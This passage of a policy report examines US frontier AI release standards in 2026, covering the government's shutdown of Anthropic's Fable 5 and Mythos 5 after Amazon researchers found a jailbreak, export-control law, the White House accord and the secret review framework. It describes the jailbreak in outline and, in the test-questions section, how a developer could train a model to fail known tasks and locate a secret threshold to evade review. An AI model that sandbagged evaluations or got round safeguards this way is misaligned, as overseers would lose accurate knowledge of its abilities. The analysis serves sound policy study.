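The EU AI Office is best placed to try this because it already receives the risk tiers that companies write for themselves. It could compare them and publish the strictest workable one as a minimum. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, so it would do better to start with hacking, where tests are most advanced, than to attempt all four risks that companies must assess at once.

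## Voluntary agreements, licensing and government pressure in the United States

No US federal law requires a frontier model to pass a test before release, but release standards can become binding without a statute. In June 2026, developers limited one model to approved customers and switched off two others worldwide because federal officials had asked or ordered them to.

Suppose a company has promised to give government testers 30 days with each new model before release. If a statute requires this, a court can fine the company for launching on the tenth day, and the company can contest the fine. If the promise is part of a contract, the other party can sue or cancel. A large customer, such as a bank or a government department, can refuse to buy the model until the tests are finished. A company that has only made a public promise mainly risks its reputation, although American consumer law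 also forbids it to deceive customers about what it has done. Officials can threaten a company that launches early with an unrelated power, such as their control over exports.

A threat from an official can influence a company more than a statute can, because nobody knows how severe the consequences could be. A company can look up the maximum fine under California's frontier AI law, but not what an angry official might do. That uncertainty gives the company a reason to do more than officials ask, and it lets officials get their way without explaining exactly what they want.

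In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Anthropic and the department were still in court in June.

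### The launch and the order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which included a voluntary testing programme. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

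Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one. It tried to make jailbreaks either narrow in scope or difficult to find, monitored use for attacks, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate them.

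Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, writes that Anthropic also claimed to have received assurances that the model was safe. Anthropic did not claim this in its statement. Officials took part in the tests, but the company did not write that they had approved the launch.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the government acted after learning of Amazon's report.

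Accounts differ on what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios much the same. Anthropic did not mention this request in its statement. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

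On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence from the Commerce Department before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement applied until further notice and covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report.

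Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks instead emphasised the jailbreak, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

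The two explanations require different remedies. A developer can respond to a jailbreak with a better filter, but it can keep out foreign spies only by checking who its customers are. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the national security concern, so it had to infer from conversations which problem to solve.

Anthropic then ran Amazon's examples through other models. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 only removed capabilities that attackers could get elsewhere.

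These results are fairly persuasive about the examples in Amazon's report, though Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. They are weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because officials also needed to know whether it would work on harder targets, where Fable 5 might succeed and the other eight models fail. Anthropic wrote that the jailbreak exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it published no experiment testing the jailbreak on harder targets.

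Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre.

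His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong but the remaining risk was still too high, or Anthropic may have described CAISI's view too favourably. Officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports that month, so outsiders could not check either account against a report from the centre.

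### How access returned

The shutdown affected companies that had no part in the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an American firm with developers in Canada, was building Fable 5 into software that drafts and manages legal cases. It sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. Security teams also lost access to Mythos 5, a tool for repairing the kind of flaw that worried officials.

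On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evidence and asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, who would decide when access could return, and what criteria the department would use to lift the order.

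Access returned in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, but that the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

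On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order entirely, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was available again to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well:

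- earlier access to new models and their safeguards, for models that "materially advance" abilities relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers;
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic did not say how many days of access it would give testers, or promise to delay a launch if they objected. The government therefore got more cooperation but no published condition for release, and neither Anthropic nor its competitors learned what result would have prevented the order.

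Anthropic proposed scoring future jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how little effort they take to use, and how easily people can find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. But it might score high on ease of use, since it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code. Anthropic had not yet explained how to combine the scores or what total should lead to a shutdown, which were the points on which it and the government disagreed.

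### The argument that this is licensing

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement. Critics from the left, the libertarian right and the conservative technology world nevertheless argue that one now exists in practice. Their argument has four premises:

1. The government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, without warning, and has done so.
2. It has published no standard that would tell a developer how to avoid this.
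3. Developers therefore treat official requests as orders.
4. Officials have used this position to decide who gets a new model and when.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, relies most on the last two. It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that together they amount to one. Its main evidence is the limited release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI began at the government's request two weeks after the order against Anthropic. It calls the testing programme voluntary "in name only".

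Londoño is more concerned about the lack of a standard. He opposes drug-style approval for AI because he expects officials to use it against companies they dislike. But he thinks the White House's approach might be worse, because a company can't appeal against a decision when nobody has given reasons for it. The FDA at least has an established process and must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks.

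The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that officials do not seem to know what precautions would satisfy them. The paper's author predicted when the president signed the order that the voluntary programme would become involuntary in practice.

The first two premises are well supported. The third is harder to establish, because OpenAI was already cooperating with officials before 12 June, and nobody outside the company knows how much the Anthropic order influenced it.

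Kessler's testimony is better evidence of government pressure than OpenAI's behaviour is. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model, and that any developer tempted to bypass the June order's process now knew this. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had publicly connected those controls with a programme that companies are supposedly free to decline.

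Even so, "licensing" is a slightly misleading term. A licensing agency applies its rules to every applicant, but Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. A developer under this system has to judge how officials feel about the company as well as how its model performs in tests.

### The case for an emergency power

The administration's supporters describe the order as a last resort. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious flaw, and Anthropic chose to keep selling the product. On this view, the government could not wait for Congress to pass a law or for a 30-day review to begin. The classified testing process did not yet exist on 12 June, and the is-informed letter that Lutnick used takes effect immediately.

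Many of the order's critics agree that a government needs some power of this kind. The Center for American Progress writes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On the evening it lost its two best models, Anthropic repeated its support for giving the government this power.

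The disagreement is therefore mostly about the conditions for using the power. The Center for American Progress would require officials to disclose when they use it, let companies challenge it in court, and perhaps let Congress overrule it. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

A time limit on the emergency order would have helped whether Anthropic or the government was right about Fable 5. The order could have expired after seven days unless officials showed a judge that the model gave attackers something they could not get from other available models. Anthropic could have finished its comparison in that time because it only had to run a few examples through eight models. The government would have had to produce its evidence by 19 June. If it had none, Fable 5 would have returned about twelve days sooner, but if the evidence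 was good, the order would have continued and other developers would have learned what to avoid.

### What export-control law covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to restrict exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send one company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

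The rule that Lutnick cited is much narrower than the letter, which required a licence for a Canadian programmer at Legion just as it did for a Russian intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.

Using a model is also unlikely to count as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. Handing over a model's weights would almost certainly qualify. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and has treated cloud computing as a service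 outside the rules.

The Commerce Department could reply in two ways. First, it could point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A foreign laboratory could extract some of Fable's abilities this way without holding the weights. The Harvard essay argues in response that programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs.

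Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, which is that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. Instructions for building a cyberweapon are an obvious example. This theory would justify a ban on giving such answers to foreigners, but a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology. Rozenshtein reads the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote use, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that already exists. On balance, the government had a good claim to control the weights, a debatable one to control use from abroad, and a weak one to control use by foreigners inside the United States.

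The four representatives also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology as subject to control. Kessler later said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He was comparing it with ordinary licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review, so he did not fully answer the representatives' question.

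Courts may never settle these points for Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge no longer has an order to suspend. Congress also exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the general law that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions, so a challenger must show that officials went beyond their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

Even a lawful export order is a poor substitute for a licensing statute, because it cannot stop an American criminal from using a model. A developer that checked its users' identities could have obeyed Lutnick's letter and kept serving American citizens and permanent residents. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly halt a general permit system for AI models if it had no plausible basis in a statute. The Brennan Center likewise concludes that only Congress can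 create and fund an independent authority to license AI models.

### Whether stopping a release restrains speech

A law from Congress would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that prevent speech instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified such a drastic step. In 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

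Software can also be speech, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Daniel Bernstein, the mathematician in the case, wanted to publish code he had written. The full court withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, and the government then relaxed its rules. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, so a developer that wanted to publish them would have a weaker claim than Bernstein.

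Fable 5 raises a different question because Anthropic was selling the model's answers and did not release its weights. Many of those answers are essays, explanations or legal arguments, which users may have a right to receive. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", a category that American sanctions law protects for free-speech reasons. The government can reply that working attack code performs a function as well as expressing ideas, and that courts allow more regulation of what code does. That reply is a strong defense of a ban on providing attack code, but a much weaker defense of an order that also blocks access to essays.

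The procedure might matter as much as the subject. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a licensing board for speech must decide quickly, allow prompt review in court and bear the burden of proof. If a court gave access to a model the same protection as a film, it would probably reject an order with no deadline, such as Lutnick's, which ran "until further notice", even if it accepted that the danger was real.

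Londoño and the Center for American Progress both worry about political control of what models write. An official who can delay a release without giving a reason can privately ask the company to change its model's answers about the president. If release depended only on a model's measured hacking ability, officials would have less opportunity to do this, because the company could show that its model had passed.

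### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September the administration tried a more cooperative approach. President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

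Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight for each company: technical controls on its models, an internal team that monitors safety, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Large companies already check their accounts in a similar way.

The accord had no deadlines at first. The White House published them on 3 December, after a meeting with the companies, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

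| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| A safety-monitoring team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards, written by the company, for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| If possible, a compliance review by independent board members | 31 January 2027 |

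The accord's outside auditors are an improvement on the White House commitments of July 2023, which had no monitoring. But under the accord each company sets its own internal standards, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write. The company also hires the auditor, a month before those standards are due. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

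None of these commitments sets a capability threshold, gives government testers access to a model or specifies a result that would stop a release. A company could meet every deadline and still launch a model in February that its auditor had not yet examined. The dispute over Fable 5 would also have happened under the accord, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous one jailbreak was, and the accord has no method for deciding that.

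The accord has no legal penalties. A developer could give parts of it some legal force by copying its new internal standards into the safety framework it publishes under California's law, because the state could then fine the developer for breaking them. According to Open Magazine, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

### Senator Warner's bill

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would give the government access to new frontier models 45 days before their release. Warner sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted, so the episode does not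 show how much support the bill had. Warner promised to keep pushing it but expected Congress to be away until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

A 45-day rule would have given officials access to Fable 5 from 25 April. They might have found Amazon's technique before the launch, when Anthropic could have repaired the filter without cutting off any customers. But the fault was in the safeguards around the model, so officials could have missed it if the rule had required Anthropic to hand over only the weights.

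Warner had earlier introduced a separate bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the minimum fine would be $100,000 for each day that a company leaves a model available without complying. That is about 0.2% of daily revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year, so the government would have to seek much more than the minimum to deter a company of that size.

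The earlier bill would not let the NSA block a model or make the developer fix what testers found. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes this as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing. Developers could no longer avoid the tests by declining to take part, as they can under the voluntary programme. If the tests went badly, though, officials would still have to persuade the company to delay the release or find another power to use against it, as they did in June.

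Other senators had been negotiating a stronger bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a draft reported in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, allowed the government to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Anthropic and several of the administration's critics wanted a law that gave the government this blocking power. By 29 September the senators' talks had stalled too, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

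## Publishing the standard or keeping it secret

While the Senate's talks stalled, the main American rules for reviewing a frontier model before release remained in a seven-page document that the White House will not publish. Federal agencies wrote this voluntary framework to carry out Executive Order 14409. The order classifies the benchmark for hacking ability but does not require officials to either classify or publish the rest of the framework.

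### The July talks and the August meeting

On 2 July, a day after Fable 5 became available again, the *Financial Times* reported that the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the agenda as benchmarks, timelines, and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad. Developers kept sharing models in the meantime, and on 21 July Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

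Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. On 3 August, a White House official said the agencies had met their 1 August deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane wrote that they had missed it, but a government list of records later dated the document 31 July.

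Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. A source quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Officials may have held more than one session, which would explain the difference. Nolan also reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

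Companies outside the process would not see the details of the White House's AI framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor reported that officials nevertheless told the invited firms they would hold a public event to promote the framework later in August. On 10 September, CBS News found that the White House still had not released the framework.

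### What is known about the contents

Almost everything the press has reported about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed. The government's list of withheld records confirms a little more.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July | Government list | Confirmed |
| Officials clear particular partners to receive a covered model early | Government list | Confirmed |
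| It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either term | People briefed, through Axios and Nolan | Reported |
| Officials from several agencies review the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs | People briefed, through Axios | Reported |
| The developer's own staff largely lose access during the review | A reading of one ambiguous phrase | Inferred |
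| When the 30 days begin, and what happens when they end | None | Unknown |

Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". The phrase is ambiguous, but Nolan takes it to mean the developer's employees. If Nolan is right, the framework restricts internal deployment, but only late in a model's development, because officials asked companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible.

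The Daily Signal (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials might later add open-weight models to the framework. Developers of open-weight models avoid a review for now, but some worry that closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, will look government-approved and that customers will prefer them.

None of these reports quotes a developer saying it has put a model through the finished framework. The best evidence that any developer has done so is a set of 28 records on the government's list, dated 25 June to 17 September. Nearly all are emails telling AI labs which trusted partners may receive a covered model before its release. The last is dated 48 days after the framework, so at least one lab was probably still following that part of the process. The earliest is consistent with the limited release of GPT-5.6, which began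 on 26 June. But the list does not identify the labs or models, and an email about partners does not show that anyone tested the model first.

### The attempts to obtain the text

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting advanced models in an unclassified reply within 30 days. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) lists their questions: what standards officials apply, which legal powers they would use, which agencies decide, how a company can challenge a decision, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability. Officials could have answered them all without revealing any test questions.

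Four days later, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, subject to nine exemptions. The group sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order provides for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework. It also notes that California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

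More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the text, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). In mid-September the White House science office gave Protect Democracy 132 pages with nearly everything of substance redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

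The agencies reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month but still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Their letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the grounds:

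- **The framework.** The agencies cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of internal advice.
- **The legal authority.** The only record they identified was a draft executive order of 24 May, which they withheld as internal and legal advice.
- **The trusted partners.** They cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality, because the names came from customer lists that companies had submitted.

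The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified. But in early August, a White House official defended the secrecy by telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That statement is hard to reconcile with the exemption, although officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been speaking loosely.

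The claim about internal advice also looks weak, because the policy was finished and officials had already presented it to companies. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, called final agency decisions of this kind "textbook public records". The agencies have a better case for withholding customer names, which a competitor could use. Their explanation also implies that labs propose their own customers and officials clear them.

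By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

### Test questions

Officials could decide separately whether to publish the test questions, the pass mark, the procedure and the result for a given model. Both sides have mostly argued about whether to publish the framework as a whole.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A developer that wants to avoid extra requirements would prefer its model to score too low on a test of hacking ability, and knowing the questions makes that easier to arrange. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks, and the standard requires a review of models that score 50 or more. If the developer knows 30 typical tasks in advance, it can train the model to fail them. The model would then solve about 60% of the other 70, score 42, and escape the review with its dangerous abilities almost intact.

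The test questions themselves can also be dangerous. A hacking test might contain unpatched software flaws, and a set of biology questions might show which steps in making a weapon are hardest.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed the setup error in the British test of the two Astra models, so readers could allow for it. The same error in a classified American test might never become known. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complains more broadly that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

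Officials could reduce the drawbacks of keeping test questions secret by letting independent experts with security clearances examine the questions in use. They could also publish old questions after replacing them and after software makers have fixed any flaws the questions involve.

### The pass mark

A secret pass mark is harder to defend, because a developer that does not know what level of ability triggers a review cannot plan for one, warn its customers or decide whether to build stronger safeguards first. Anthropic has a similar problem with export controls. The commerce secretary lifted the order against its models but reserved the right to restore it "should circumstances change", which gives the company no standard to meet.

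If the test is sound, officials need not worry that developers will aim just below a public threshold, because a developer that deliberately builds a less dangerous model has done what the government wanted. The greater risk is that a developer hides its model's abilities, and secret test questions already make that harder. A published threshold would also reveal to foreign governments what worries American officials, but OpenAI and its competitors already publish their own hacking thresholds in some detail.

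Keeping the pass mark secret also favours companies that use the system often. Suppose a developer has its own hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, which closely tracks the classified one. Each time it asks whether a version is covered, the answer rules out part of the range. With well-chosen versions, it could halve the range each time and locate the threshold to within one point after seven answers, since

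2⁷ = 128.

Real versions would not be so well spaced, but a large company would still learn something from each answer. A newcomer with its first strong model would have no earlier answers to learn from.

Publishing only a number, such as "50% on a classified test", would not help a new developer much if it can't take the test. The government would need to describe the ability in plain terms, such as taking control of a defended company network without human help in half of attempts. It could also publish a practice test of similar difficulty. A developer whose model scored well above or below the line on the practice test would know which side the model was probably on, and only borderline models would need a ruling.

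### The procedure

The procedure covers when the review period starts, which officials decide, how trusted partners are chosen and whether there is a right of appeal. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The Daily Signal reports two defences of the secrecy: national security, and the fact that the framework is still changing. National security could justify withholding a few details, such as where the government stores models and how it protects them, but it doesn't justify hiding when a 30-day period begins. The second defence is weaker still, because officials can publish the framework and revise it later, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their safety frameworks.

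Secrecy makes favouritism much harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Nobody has reported anything like this. But if it happened, outsiders would have no list of partners or criteria they could use to show that the decision was unfair.

Naming every partner is also risky, because it would show thieves which organisations have access to a powerful model. Anthropic accepted that risk for the eleven Project Glasswing partners it named. Officials could keep the names secret and still publish the selection criteria, the number of applicants and the number they refused.

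A secret procedure may also weaken a voluntary programme. Semafor reports industry concerns that firms left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know too little about. Companies that do join want to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That motive is strongest for companies that already deal with officials and weakest for newcomers, so the developers the government knows least about may be the least likely to join.

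### The result for a given model

Officials have good reasons to delay publishing a result. If they announced that a model could break into a common type of server, they would tell criminals where to look before anyone had repaired the flaw. The report may also contain the developer's trade secrets.

These reasons weaken once the model is on sale. The British and American institutes published most of their joint results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet within weeks of its release, and the British report on the Astra models gave success rates and costs but no instructions for copying the attacks.

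The United States has moved toward secrecy. Besides pausing CAISI's public reports, officials told it to take down its May announcement of new testing agreements, according to a source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). A hospital choosing a model therefore can't find out from the government whether anyone tested it, how long the testers had or whether they asked for changes. Companies can advertise good results and keep quiet about bad ones.

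Congress would have a similar problem judging the programme itself. If officials reviewed ten models and asked for changes to none, the models might all have been safe or the test might have been too easy. Legislators would need at least summaries of the results to tell which.

### Proposals for partial disclosure

The most complete proposal comes from De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some technical detail secret. She borrows her main idea from export controls, under which the government has long published thresholds such as the length of an encryption key while classifying its own methods of assessment. For AI, she proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. Her other proposals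 are:

- a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a defined legal power;
- five possible outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named law;
- written reasons for each decision, with narrow redactions, and an appeal to another authority;
- published criteria for trusted partners;
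- annual figures on the number of reviews, their length and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction.

Giving developers written reasons would preserve the main benefits of secrecy, because the questions and detailed findings would stay classified. A developer that collected enough of these reasons might work out what the test contains. Officials could limit this risk by describing the kind of ability that caused concern and leaving out the task that revealed it.

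The public screen would be harder to design than the comparison with encryption suggests, because a model's hacking ability can't be counted like the bits in a key. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether their model will face review. Only a compute threshold would let them do that, but as she recognises, developers can stay under one while making a model more capable in other ways.

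Annual figures would also come too late. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a yearly report could describe models that customers had already replaced. A hospital also couldn't learn anything about the model it uses from an average review time, such as 19 days. Officials could instead publish a short notice when each model is publicly released, giving the length and outcome of its review.

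The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check the classified standards, which would keep the questions secret. The centres could catch technical mistakes, but the public would have to trust their judgement unless the centres also published a summary of it.

It also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on an organisation's function. A company that maintains software used by most hospitals, for example, might qualify regardless of its connections to the White House. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the tests and would make favouritism easier to spot. If places were limited, officials would still have to choose among qualified applicants, so they should also publish how they rank them.

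In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner asks Congress for a disclosure rule, which would have forced officials to explain the order against Anthropic. The rule might not have covered GPT-5.6, because the White House maintained that OpenAI had decided the timing and scope of its release. A disclosure law would therefore have to cover official requests as well as orders.

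Officials could answer Conner's three questions without revealing the classified benchmark. The question about foreign governments is the most urgent for allies. In September, when the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers until American officials had finished, Britain had no published text it could check to see whether the framework required this.

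## Competition between developers and the incentive to keep an agreement

A developer that has agreed to a release standard may still want to break it once its model is ready. When the developer signs, the model may not exist and a delay costs nothing. By launch day, it has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to release something similar. Game theorists call this problem a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), because both sides would gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

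### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have agreed to hold back their new models until testers have finished with them. The invented numbers below represent everything each company gains from a release, with A's gain first.

| | B holds back | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A releases early** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

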